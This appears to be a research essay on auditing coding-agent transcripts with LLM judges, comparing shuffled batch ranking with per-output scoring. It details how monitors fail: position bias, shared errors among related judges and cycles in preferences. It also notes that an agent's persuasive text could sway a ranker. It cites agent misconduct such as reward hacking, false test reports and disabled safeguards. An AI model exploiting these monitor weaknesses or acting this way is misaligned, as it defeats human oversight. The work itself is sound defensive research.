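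Agrawal and colleagues conjecture a formula that gives about 1,160 calls, instead of 20,000, for finding the top 200 of 10,000 outputs in batches of ten. They have checked it only up to 800 items, so this is a rough guide. With that few calls, the ranker would see most outputs only once. The method assumes that the ranker always gives the same answer about the same pair, and Agrawal and colleagues leave noisy answers as an open problem. If the ranker mistakenly put a harmful output below a routine one, the program could treat that order as settled and never check it again. For an audit, I expect that risk to matter more than the saving in calls.

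### Outputs that drop out early

Ranking in shuffled batches also drops outputs for good. SiftRank cuts an output only after a poor average over several trials, but then never compares it with anything again. Gross criticises setwise ranking with heapsort because one wrong answer can eliminate a relevant document. Shin and colleagues offer a quicker but riskier optional first step, which shuffles the items into small bins once, keeps a fixed number from each and discards the rest. They acknowledge that this can lose good items.

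How much it matters that a harmful output is dropped early depends on how many outputs the reviewer can read. The first round of the firmware test kept 9% of the chains. The same cut would keep about 940 of 10,000 outputs, so a harmful output that just missed it would rank 941st or lower, and a reviewer who stops at 200 would never see it. If the cut kept only 100, the reviewer would also read some of the dropped outputs and might still find it.

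An audit doesn't need a single winner, so the program can stop refining when the number of outputs left is close to the audit budget. This saves little, because the late rounds use few calls. Extra trials in the first round would be more useful, since most of the dropping happens there. A developer could also put a few randomly chosen frozen outputs back into later rounds. If some of them rose to the top, the first cut was too severe.

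New outputs are also hard to add, because a mean position is only meaningful among outputs that went through the same trials, and an agent's transcripts arrive all week. Gross lists adding new items to a finished ranking as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a developer would have to rank each day's or week's outputs separately, or rerun part of the ranking whenever a new output arrived.

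### A cut-off when nothing is harmful

In batches of ten, the average position is always 5.5, whether the week contains 20 harmful outputs or none. In a week with none, the ranker will probably rank harmless outputs that look a little like the described behaviour near the top, such as transcripts of an agent editing test files for good reasons. These outputs will get low mean positions in trial after trial, and the curve will bend just after them.

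An example from Gross's October 2025 talk unintentionally shows that a clear inflection point doesn't mean the top items fit the criterion. The task was to find the most mathematical of 25 domain endings by ranking them in groups of five. After one trial, .xxx was among the leaders. After several more, the ranking had a clear inflection point with .simp and .xyz on top, although neither has much to do with mathematics.

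Chance alone can also produce low means. If a ranker put every batch in random order, the lowest mean position among 10,000 outputs after ten trials would be about 2.2. Around 200 outputs would have means below 3.6, the cutoff in the larger domain example, which is enough to fill the whole review budget. More trials would pull these means back towards 5.5, but not those of the innocent test edits, because the ranker consistently places those near the top.

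Gross advises rewording the prompt if the list is disappointing, and repeating this until the results look right. This makes sense for someone who knows roughly what a good answer looks like, but an auditor may be looking for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. A safer check is to plant a few outputs known to be harmful before the ranking starts. If every real output ranks well below them, the week's outputs are probably free of that kind of harm. If the planted outputs rank in the middle of the list, the ranker isn't detecting the behaviour at all, no matter how sharp the bend is.

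## Which errors do repeats average out, and which remain?

Repeating a ranking in fresh random batches reduces errors that change from one trial to the next. It does not correct mistakes the ranker makes every time, such as accepting an agent's false report that all tests pass. How much an audit gains from more trials depends on which kind of error is larger.

### An output's position in one trial

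To separate the errors, write an output's position in a single trial as a sum:

position = standing + order effect + batch effect + bias + noise

- The standing is the average position that a careful human reader would give the output, over all the batches it could land in.
- The order effect is how far its place in the prompt moves it up or down in this trial.
- The batch effect is how far its batch-mates move it. An output that shares a batch with a worse case can come second at best.
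- The bias is how much higher or lower the ranker places it than the careful reader would, on average over all shuffles.
- The noise is everything else, including the randomness with which a language model picks its words.

On average, shuffling keeps order and batch effects from favoring any output. Every output is equally likely to land in each of the ten places in the prompt, so the expected order effect is the same for all of them. The expected batch effect is also the same, because every output draws its batch-mates from the same queue. (An output can't be its own batch-mate, but this hardly matters among 10,000.) The two effects therefore shift every output's average position by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

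Over a few trials, one output may still get better list positions or weaker competitors than another. The errors from position and competitors shrink along with the noise as trials are added. If these three sources of error have a combined variance of σ² in one trial, the mean over T trials has variance σ²/T, so halving the typical error takes four times as many trials. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, which is the same in every trial. Text that an agent writes to sway the ranker would also act as bias.

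*CyclicJudge* (2026), which is about grading AI models with several judges, uses a similar sum but gives each judge a single bias that applies to everything it grades. This bias doesn't affect a ranking because it shifts all outputs equally, but bias that differs between outputs can change which ones are chosen for audit.

The sum is a simplification, because position can affect some transcripts more than others. Suppose a ranker misses more in the middle of a prompt, and this lowers long transcripts in the ranking more than short ones. Shuffling puts all transcripts in the middle equally often, but the long ones still drop further on average, and that drop counts as bias in the sum.

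### How many trials separate two outputs?

Let w be the chance that the ranker places an output above another one drawn at random from the queue. The output's position is one plus the number of batch-mates that the ranker puts above it. There are S − 1 batch-mates, and each goes above it with probability 1 − w, so

expected position = 1 + (S − 1)(1 − w).

This holds even if the ranker's mistakes within a batch are correlated, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. If the ranker also gives the same answer about the same pair every time and never contradicts itself, then w is the share of the queue that the ranker places below the output, which gives the output's position after very many trials.

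| w | Expected position in a batch of ten | Eventual place among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.09 | about 100th |
| 0.98 | 1.18 | about 200th |
| 0.97 | 1.27 | about 300th |
| 0.90 | 1.90 | about 1,000th |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | about 5,000th |

Reviewers with time for 200 outputs would stop at an expected position of about 1.18, so they would not read an output that beats 97% of the queue.

The expected positions of outputs with w = 0.97 and w = 0.90 differ by 0.63. If the nine comparisons in a batch are independent, a position has variance 9w(1 − w), which is 0.26 for the stronger output and 0.81 for the weaker. The standard error of the difference between their mean positions over T trials is then √(1.07/T), or 0.33 after 10 trials and 0.15 after 50. The gap is about 1.9 standard errors at 10 trials and 4.3 at 50, so the chance that the two means are in the wrong order falls from about 3%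 to about one in 100,000.

It is fair to assume the nine comparisons are independent if chance only affects which other outputs are in the batch. That assumption is too optimistic if the ranker sometimes misreads the output itself, because all nine comparisons then go wrong together. Suppose the stronger output ranks first in 94% of trials and at a random position in the other 6%, while the weaker one ranks first in 80% and at a random position in the other 20%. Their expected positions are still 1.27 and 1.90, but the gap is now only 0.8 standard errors at 10 trials and 1.7 at 50.

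The outputs on either side of the reviewers' stopping point are much harder to separate. Those that belong in 150th and 250th place have expected positions of 1.14 and 1.23. Even with independent comparisons, ten trials separate them by only half a standard error, and separating them by two standard errors would take about 170 trials. Later rounds help because they compare these two outputs only with other strong candidates. If the first round keeps the best 940 outputs, their expected positions move apart to 2.4 and 3.4, and ten trials separate them by 1.8 standard errors.

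More trials can also make reviewers less likely to read a harmful output that the ranker consistently underrates, because averaging removes the luck that might have exposed the mistake. Suppose a careful reader would put an output in the top 20, but the agent's reassuring summary always leads the ranker to place it 1,000th. After one trial, 1,000 outputs have come first in their batches, and the reviewers pick 200 of them at random. The misjudged output has a 39% chance of coming first, and so about an 8% chance of being read. After ten trials with no later rounds, about 220 outputs have lost to at most one batch-mate in total, enough to fill the budget. The misjudged output has less than a 0.1% chance of being one of them.

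### What shuffling achieves in tests

In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced shuffling and averaging for language-model rankings, which they called permutation self-consistency. They gave a model the same list 20 times in different orders, then computed the single ranking that disagreed with the 20 results on the fewest pairs. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to sort ten arithmetic expressions by value. Its separate rankings had a typical Kendall correlation of 0.64 with the right order, and the combined ranking reached 0.75. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the share of wrong pairs fell from 18% to 12%. GPT-4 started with fewer mistakes and improved less, from 0.84 to 0.90.

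When ranking 20 web passages, GPT-3.5 was more likely to reverse a pair from the middle of the list, while GPT-4 was more likely to reverse a pair near the end. A ranker trained on shuffled lists gained almost nothing from the method. These models are long out of date, but the last result suggests that the benefit depends on how sensitive the ranker is to order. Developers can measure that sensitivity on their own ranker in an afternoon.

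Tang and colleagues also prove that the combined ranking converges to the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that part of every ranking is right and the rest is in random order. The model then gets any pair wrong less than half the time, so with enough shuffles the majority is right. This assumption excludes bias toward the wrong order. If the model gets a pair wrong 40% of the time, the majority of 21 rankings will be wrong 17% of the time, but if it gets the pair wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 83% of the time, and more rankings will raise that figure.

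Permutation self-consistency reorders one fixed list, so each item always appears with the same others. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of changing those other items. For each query, they put one relevant document into 30 batches and counted how often a small model marked it as relevant. The batches were identical in the first version, differed in order in the second, and differed in both order and the other documents in the third. With ten documents per batch, the variance of the answers was 0.062, 0.103 and 0.113, respectively. By subtraction, about 55% of the variance in the third version came from the model's own randomness, 36% from order and 9% from the other documents. This split is only a rough guide because the sources overlap somewhat.

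The averages are more worrying than the variances, because the model marked the relevant document as relevant only 27% or 28% of the time in all three versions. Changing the order and the accompanying documents made its answers more varied but no more accurate. The ranking can still work, since a document marked relevant 27% of the time can come first if irrelevant ones are marked relevant 5% of the time. But a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 27% of the time has a total variance of about 0.197, and variation between repeats of the same query accounts for only 0.113 of it. The other two fifths must come from differences between queries. The model presumably recognised some relevant documents nearly every time and others hardly ever, and repeats would not help with those it hardly ever recognised.

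Huang and colleagues then ranked 100 documents by repeatedly drawing random batches of ten. On a set of queries that require reasoning, the results had almost stopped improving after 300 calls, when each document had appeared in about 30 batches. Other studies found that returns diminish sooner. Tang and colleagues got about two thirds of the benefit of 20 shuffles from five, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which put each question to a judge 50 times, found that the gains tail off after about 20 repeats. For a queue of 10,000 outputs, putting each output in 30 batches of ten would take 30,000 calls in the first round alone. Huang and colleagues' own method, TS-SetRank, saves calls by filling later batches with documents that look promising or uncertain. It was clearly ahead of random batches after 50 calls but only slightly ahead after 100.

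The results on one dataset, Touché-2020, show bias. Keyword search alone had an nDCG@10 of 0.441, and ranking in random batches lowered this to 0.291. Runs with three random seeds gave similar scores (standard deviation 0.025), so chance can't explain the drop. Either the ranker consistently preferred the wrong documents or the labels are flawed.

Bito, Ren and He (August 2026) isolated the effect of input order in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. They had three small models rank lists of 25 films or books, showing each list in 20 different orders with all other randomness switched off. Two rankings of the same films had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.58 to 0.64. Averaging the rankings from three shuffles at a time raised this to between 0.72 and 0.75, so about one pair of films in seven or eight was still ordered differently.

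Another method in the same test, STELLA, corrects for a model's tendency to favour certain positions in the prompt. It gave films a fairly equal chance of a high rank wherever they appeared, but its rankings of the same films were almost unrelated to each other, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.12. STELLA still put a relevant film in the top five more often than any other method did, for all three models, so choosing the most stable method would have meant rejecting the most accurate one by that measure.

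An audit could reduce the order effect faster by rotating the outputs through the places in the prompt instead of ordering them at random. In ten trials, a program can put every output in each of the ten places exactly once. Pairwise ranking does the same with two places when the model compares every pair in both orders. In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026) show that if the first place adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a model's choice, averaging the two orders cancels that amount exactly. With ten places the cancellation would be less exact, because a bad place in the prompt can lower the rank of the strongest outputs, but a good place can't raise them above first.

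### Can disagreement show where more trials are needed?

A program could run fewer extra trials if it added them only where the ranking is unstable. An obvious approach is to have the model rank a list presented in two different orders and add trials if the results disagree. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested whether such disagreement predicts disagreement across other orders. Two models with 7 billion parameters ranked lists of 20 films or videos, each presented in eight orders. Disagreement between two orders correlated only weakly with disagreement among four others, at −0.06 to 0.28 depending on the model and dataset. When the four included the original two, the correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72, largely because the same rankings were on both sides of the comparison.

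Disagreement also did not reliably predict whether averaging would help. Du's target was a fair balance between popular and obscure items. With both models, averaging moved the results closer to that target for films but further from it for videos.

These are small models working on recommendations, so the exact correlations may not carry over to an audit. But reusing data is also a problem for SiftRank's stopping rule, because each new mean includes all the earlier trials. After 45 trials, even a fall from first place to last moves an output's mean by less than 0.2, so the means will look settled by then however erratic the ranker is. A fairer test would split the trials in half, rank the outputs using each half separately, and compare the two lists.

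### Preferences that run in circles

A ranker can also contradict itself by putting A above B, B above C, and C above A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three chatbots in pairs. Its preferences formed a cycle on 4% of questions when the chatbots were clearly unequal in quality, and on 8% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23% throughout, close to the 25% expected from random choices. Position bias caused some but not all of these cycles. Averaging over all the questions to compare the chatbots as a whole removed the cycles, but an audit can't do that because it needs to rank individual outputs.

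Strict cycles can be much rarer. Zeng and colleagues compared every pair of 100 web passages and called a pair tied if the model's answer changed when the passages swapped order. With GPT-4, only about 79 of the 161,700 possible groups of three formed a cycle. Including milder contradictions, 2.8% of the groups were inconsistent. In most of these, A tied with B and B tied with C, but C beat A.

Contradictions do the most damage to sorting algorithms that depend on a chain of single comparisons. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the starting order, so that the best candidates began at the bottom, the nDCG@10 of a simple sort with Mixtral-8x7B fell from 0.65 to 0.40. Random batches have no fixed starting order, and a ranker can't return a cycle within one list. Averaging always produces some order, since every output has a w, but that order depends on what else is in the queue.

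Take K, F and C from the earlier example, where K and F are harmful and C is a harmless rewrite of a test. Suppose the ranker puts K above F, F above C, and C above K. In a week when 3% of the 10,000 outputs in the queue resemble C, the ranker puts about 300 outputs above K but below F. K then ends up near 300th place and F near the top, although the ranker puts K above F whenever they share a batch. With batches of ten, that happens only about once in 1,100 trials. In a week with no outputs like C, K comes first. The cycle creates a bias that depends on the week's other outputs, and more trials would only reproduce it more precisely.

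### A stable ranking can be wrong

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that are both called consistency, which are whether a model's comparisons are free of cycles and whether two runs produce the same ranking. A program that shuffles a list has no cycles within a run, but its ranking changes every time, while one that always sorts alphabetically gives the same ranking every time, even though neither program evaluates the content of the items.

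A real model can also do better than others on one of these properties and worse on the other. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models compare homeless households by their need for housing, and emergency patients by urgency. A Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. A Qwen model had the most similar rankings from run to run on all four, even though it had the most cycles on three of them. They note that neither measure can detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

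Agreement between repeated runs is still some evidence that a ranking is good. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, had four models rank 100 passages 20 times for each query. Queries with more agreement tended to have better rankings, but the correlation between agreement and a version of nDCG@10 was only 0.34 to 0.39. The models' own statements of confidence were less useful, since most were above 0.8 however good or bad the ranking was. An auditor could reasonably treat low agreement as a warning, but high agreement doesn't show that the ranker found the harmful outputs.

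Repeatability also depends on settings that have little effect on accuracy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models as essay graders. Between 38% and 100% of the variation in a judge's repeated marks came from its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting the temperature to zero made the marks more repeatable but left each judge about as harsh or lenient as before, which the paper summarizes as "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives a general theorem that a judge's reliability and validity place no limits on each other.

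Human labels are therefore hard to do without, but they also need care. In the same paper, judges blind to the quality they were supposed to measure still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets.

### Sixteen judges and 2,904 transcripts

The most relevant measurements for an audit are in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The paper studied pointwise scores rather than listwise rankings, but it used agent transcripts and tested repeats directly.

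Apollo Research took real coding sessions and had a model insert a failure into each one. A filter removed results that looked implausible, leaving 2,904 transcripts. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of other safety and security problems. Sixteen models then scored every transcript for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. The judges were given the type of failure to grade, but not its location or intended severity.

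The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores (1 means the same order). Unwanted deletions were the easiest failures to score for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. Some judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, were harsh overall, and others, such as the Claude models, were lenient. If a judge is equally harsh or lenient on every output, this affects alert thresholds but not the ranking.

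Two published examples show errors that do affect a ranking. In one, an agent assigned to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made changes to production data that were hard to reverse. Its reference severity was 8. In the other, an agent committed a website token that is public by design, and the reference severity was 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lenient judge, gave both transcripts a 2, and GPT-5.5, the harsh one, gave both a 7, so neither separated the serious case from the trivial one. Opus 4.8 did better, with a 5 and a 3. Apollo Research chose these cases to illustrate disagreement, so they aren't typical.

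Sonnet 4.6 had noticed the violation in the production case but discounted it because the fix was correct and the system was internal. Claude models often discounted violations this way when the work looked like internal development, as most transcripts do in an audit of a developer's own coding agents. Harmless transcripts already score near the bottom, so the discount would mainly lower the scores of harmful ones, bringing them closer to the harmless ones.

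Averaging repeated runs of the same judge helped little, especially with the largest models, whose scores barely changed between runs. Averaging scores from different models helped more. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together reached a rank correlation of 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo Research selected these combinations using the same transcripts it tested them on, so the true gains are probably a little smaller. Even for small judges, a second call to a different model nearly always beat a second call to the same one.

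Judges from the same company sometimes make similar errors. For each transcript, Apollo Research subtracted the judge's score from the reference score and measured how these residuals correlated between judges. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Every winning combination of two or three judges mixed models from different companies.

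All of these figures depend on reference scores that models produced. A separate pipeline of several models, which was given the failure in each transcript, scored and corrected the cases in stages. Staff adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases that they checked by hand. This suggests that the reference has few obvious errors, but any mistake that the pipeline and the judges share would still be scored as correct. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other at 0.93, more than any judge agreed with the reference. The two may share errors, or the reference may be wrong in places where they are right, and the data are not enough to tell which.

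The failures were also synthetic and far more common than in a real queue. A correlation of 0.90 over the whole scale doesn't establish that the worst 2% are ranked highest, and only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts had the highest severity.

### How much do different models help?

If k judges have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

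k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. At r = 0.78, two judges are worth 1.12 and no number of them is worth more than 1.28. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine models that classified texts, which makes the nine worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

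Choosing better models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies.

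Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. A developer that ranks its agents' transcripts with its own model may face the same problem. If a bad argument persuaded the agent that switching off a safeguard was fine, a closely related ranker may accept the argument too.

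Batched ranking needs many trials anyway, so a developer could divide them among models from three companies without making extra calls. Every ranker returns positions from 1 to 10, so there would be no need to adjust for harsh or lenient scoring. But averaging the positions can push an output too far down the list if only some rankers place it high. If two always put it first and the third places it at random, its mean position is 2.5, which would probably leave it well outside a budget of 200 in 10,000. Reviewers would see it if they kept three separate lists and read the top 67 outputs of each. They would read less far down each list, though, and so would miss more of the outputs that all three rankers rank as only moderately suspicious.

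## Is ranking in lists better than scoring one output at a time?

Ranking 10,000 outputs in shuffled batches takes about 20 times as much processing as scoring each one once, so it is worthwhile only if it finds noticeably more harm. On search benchmarks, it has only a small advantage over a well-designed score. Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this for audits, which is to have one model rank a queue of agent transcripts in lists and also score them separately, then count the harmful ones near the top of each ordering. The evidence so far favours scoring everything and using lists only to choose among outputs with similar scores.

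### Why scores bunch together

Language models tend to use only a small part of a numerical scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviewers' ratings ranged from 1 to 10, but 97% of the model's ratings fell between 6 and 8. Its highest score went to 87 papers, so someone with time to read 20 could not have chosen them by score. Some developers try to prevent this in the prompt. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts its monitor to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and to avoid keeping to multiples of 5 or 10.

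A model can compare two papers without using a rating scale. Huang and Zhou also had the model compare papers in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. With a pass mark of 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.42 for direct scoring and 0.41 for Elo. Elo looked better because Huang and Zhou had stretched its ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10, which pushed many more papers below the pass mark. They then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's pass mark to reject the correct share of papers. This time, direct scoring agreed with the human decisions slightly better than Elo did, and it used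 three calls per paper instead of 12.5.

Scores that bunch near the top cause two problems, a misplaced threshold and ties. A developer can fix the first by moving the threshold. Ties are harder to fix because the judge has to supply more information. It can use a finer scale, score each output several times, or rank the tied outputs in lists. Some providers also reveal the probability of each grade, so a program can average the grades weighted by their probabilities.

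### How much better are lists in search?

By 2025 most researchers in information retrieval believed that language models compare texts better than they score them. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual tests had been unfair to scoring, because many let the model answer only "relevant" or "not relevant".

They took ten public search datasets and used BM25 to find 100 candidates for each query, cutting each document to its first 300 words. Four large models of the time then ordered the candidates by separate scores and by two list methods, both of which showed the model 20 documents at a time. The finest scale had 11 grades, each with a short description, from "completely irrelevant" at 0 to "perfect match" at 10. With GPT-4o, they also tried coarser scales. Averaging its results over the ten datasets gives:

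| Method | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Scores, 2 grades | 0.527 |
| Scores, 3 grades | 0.558 |
| Scores, 5 grades | 0.568 |
| Scores, 7 grades | 0.574 |
| Scores, 11 grades | 0.571 |
| Lists, sliding window | 0.585 |

Moving from two grades to 11 shrinks the advantage of lists from 0.058 to 0.014. More than half of that reduction comes from adding a third grade, and going beyond seven grades doesn't reduce the advantage further.

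The other models, using 11 grades, gave mixed results. On the same average, sliding windows were ahead by 0.021 with Llama 3.1 405B and by 0.001 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but behind by 0.010 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lists were better with 95% confidence in nine of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all on the same three datasets. Lists also used about 3.4 times as many tokens.

Godfrey and colleagues then had the models return a grade for each document along with the order. This barely affected the order, so a ranker can supply both. But the grades were often worse than those from separate calls. Grades from both list methods were significantly worse at distinguishing relevant documents from irrelevant ones in 15 or 17 of the 40 combinations, depending on the measure. At least one list method was significantly better in ten. A developer who needs grades for a threshold should probably get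 them from separate calls.

One of their results favours lists, and it may matter more for an audit than the results on public benchmarks because the data, like a developer's transcripts, were private and new. They built two private datasets from documents on US tax law, with 334 queries and expert labels from 2024. Ranking documents in lists beat scoring them one at a time with 95% confidence in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gain was about 0.01 to 0.03 for GPT-4o and up to 0.06 for Llama. The models may have memorised parts of the public benchmarks, which would make any two methods look alike, but they could not have memorised most of these labels.

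### Does the answer depend on the model?

Small models have particular trouble with long lists. *長文脈LLMによるゼロショット文書ランキングにおけるランキング手法とモデル規模が有効性・効率性に与える影響* (沖本, 中野 and 官上, 2026), a study from the Japanese internet company LINE Yahoo, gave 11 models 100 web passages in a single prompt. The models either ranked the passages or graded each one from 0 to 5.

Grading did better than ordering with five of the six small open models. With Qwen2.5-32B, grading reached an nDCG@10 of 0.656, against 0.497 for ordering. 沖本 and colleagues examined the answers and found that small models asked to order items often repeated the same labels in a loop or broke the required format. Among the five commercial models, ordering did better with three and grading with two.

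The grades came from one shared prompt instead of separate calls, so this comparison does not test pointwise scoring as an audit would use it. It gives better evidence about list length. Sliding windows of 20 passages beat both single-prompt methods with every model. With Qwen2.5-7B, ordering and grading scored almost the same at 20 passages (0.604 and 0.612), but at 100 passages ordering fell to 0.464 and grading only to 0.569. Batches of ten would avoid most of this loss.

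Shin and colleagues report a much worse result for scoring. Two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had to find the ten best matches among 5,183 scientific abstracts by scoring each one from 1 to 5,000, and their accuracy was close to zero. However, the same models also did terribly when they ranked the abstracts in lists. The successful lists came from RankZephyr, a model trained specifically to rank. The experiment therefore shows the value of that training, but provides little evidence about whether a given model should score or rank. It also covered only 25 queries, and a scale with 5,000 values is an odd choice for a small model.

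### What tests on agent transcripts show

The closest test on transcripts is in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). A reward hack is a trick that earns a good score without doing the task, such as changing a test so that it always passes. The paper's benchmark, TRACE, has 517 synthetic coding transcripts, 249 of them without hacks. Models had to flag the transcripts with hacks, and received them either one at a time or in random groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2's detection rate rose from 45% for single transcripts to 63% in groups.

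The detection rate here is a macro F1 score, which averages how well the model does on hacked and on clean transcripts. On a roughly even mix of the two, random guessing would score about 50%, so 45% is worse than chance. The models were probably too reluctant to flag anything. When judging single transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no clean ones but missed most of the hacks. It also improved the most when given groups of ten, by 34 percentage points. Some of the gain could come from a greater willingness to flag, as with the pass mark in Huang and Zhou's test. If so, sorting transcripts by suspicion scores given one at a time might have worked nearly as well.

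Hacks were also common in these groups. Even in the cleanest setting, where the models were best at identifying the type of hack, one transcript in ten contained a hack. At a base rate of 0.2%, about 98% of batches of ten would contain no harmful transcripts.

Pairwise tests give stronger evidence that comparison can help. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) studied agents that save notes or programs for later use. Before an agent saves one, a judge model compares a transcript of the agent using it with a transcript of an alternative run from the same starting point. On customer-service conversations, comparing transcripts raised the average AUROC over nine judge models from 0.681 to 0.826. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.188 and reached 0.940, while Claude Opus 5 started higher, at 0.895, and reached 0.937.

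The wording of the question also mattered. In simpler tests in small grid worlds, Duan and colleagues showed three judges both runs but asked only whether the new one was unsafe. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.391 with this question and 0.925 when it was asked to compare the runs, while GPT-4o's was 0.648 and 0.922, respectively. Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better when it wasn't asked to compare them.

These pairs are far more alike than ten random transcripts from a week's queue. In another test, which is closer to an audit, they paired each of 600 transcripts from a public benchmark with a transcript already known to be safe. Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.646 when it judged transcripts alone, 0.717 when it compared each with a random safe transcript, and 0.771 when the safe transcript came from a similar task. But two thirds of the transcripts were unsafe, and in a real queue nobody has checked that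 the other transcripts in the batch are safe.

Comparisons and scores should mostly agree when the difference in severity is large. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark about household robots and similar agents, sorted hazards into four levels by averaging two models' severity scores. People who compared 30 pairs of hazards from different levels agreed with the scores on 28 of them. GPT-5.2 agreed on 84% of a much larger set of pairs.

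A proper test for audits would give list ranking and individual scoring the same model and the same number of tokens. If ranking processes each output 20 times, the model should also score each output individually 20 times and average the results. Otherwise, ranking might do better only because it used more computation.

### A quiet day and a busy day

Scores have another advantage that search benchmarks do not measure, which is that they can be compared across days. Suppose reviewers read the top three outputs every day. A judge also scores each output from 0 to 10, and the developer considers anything from 6 upward worth reviewing. These are the first four outputs on two invented days:

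| Place | Tuesday | Score | Wednesday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent renames a test without asking | 2 | Agent deletes a customer database | 10 |
| 2 | Agent leaves debugging messages in code | 1 | Agent turns off security alerts | 9 |
| 3 | Agent corrects a typo | 0 | Agent copies a password into public code | 8 |
| 4 | Agent drafts a release note | 0 | Agent invents a test result | 7 |

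On Tuesday the reviewers read three outputs that need no review. The renamed test is Tuesday's most severe output, so a good ranker puts it first in every batch. Its mean position is therefore 1.0, the same as that of the deleted database on Wednesday. On Wednesday the reviewers stop before they reach the invented test result. A score threshold of 6 would have sent them nothing on Tuesday and four outputs on Wednesday.

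A score can also trigger an alert as soon as an agent finishes, while a ranker has to wait for other outputs to compare. With scores, auditors can compare systems that were never in the same queue. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) grades each run from 0 to 5 and reports the share of runs at 3 or above for each of 12 models. Its main measure depends only on that cut-off because judges differ in how they use the finer steps of the scale.

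All of this assumes that the developer keeps the same judge and prompt. After changing either, the developer would need to rescore some old outputs to find out how much the scoring scale had shifted.

Scoring each output in a separate call also prevents other outputs from affecting its score. If a reviewer questions a score of 7, the developer can rerun that one call. In listwise ranking, an output's mean position depends on which other outputs were in its batches, and text that one agent writes to sway the ranker could change the positions of the nine other outputs in a batch.

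A fixed reference point can give lists some of these abilities. A developer could put the same borderline output in every batch and send people only the outputs that usually rank above it. The reference takes up one of the ten places in each batch, and the choice of reference matters. Huang and Zhou tried something similar with scores. When they showed the model three papers with known ratings, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.42 to 0.37. They think this happened mainly because their reference papers covered too little of the scale.

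### Score everything, then rank the band at the cut-off

A hybrid gets most of the benefits of both methods. The judge scores every output, and the ranker then orders only those with scores near the cutoff for what reviewers have time to audit.

In the earlier example, reviewers can read 200 of the 10,000 outputs in the queue. Suppose 160 outputs score 7 or more, and another 600 score exactly 6. The reviewers will read all 160, so ranking those would only change the order in which they are read. The other 40 places go to outputs that scored 6, and ranking those 600 would determine which 40 the reviewers read.

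Ranking 600 outputs takes about 1,200 calls with batches of ten, ten trials and half of the outputs kept after each round. Each call covers ten outputs, so the ranker processes about 12,000, counting repeats. Adding the 10,000 that the judge has already scored brings the total to about 22,000, compared with 200,000 for ranking the whole queue.

The gain depends on how well the ranker separates outputs that the judge could not. If six of the 600 are harmful, filling the 40 places at random would catch 0.4 of them on average. A ranker with an AUROC of 0.75 within this band would catch about 1.7, assuming the harmful and harmless outputs each follow a bell curve of the same width. This would be a useful gain for little extra compute, but nobody has measured a ranker's AUROC within such a band.

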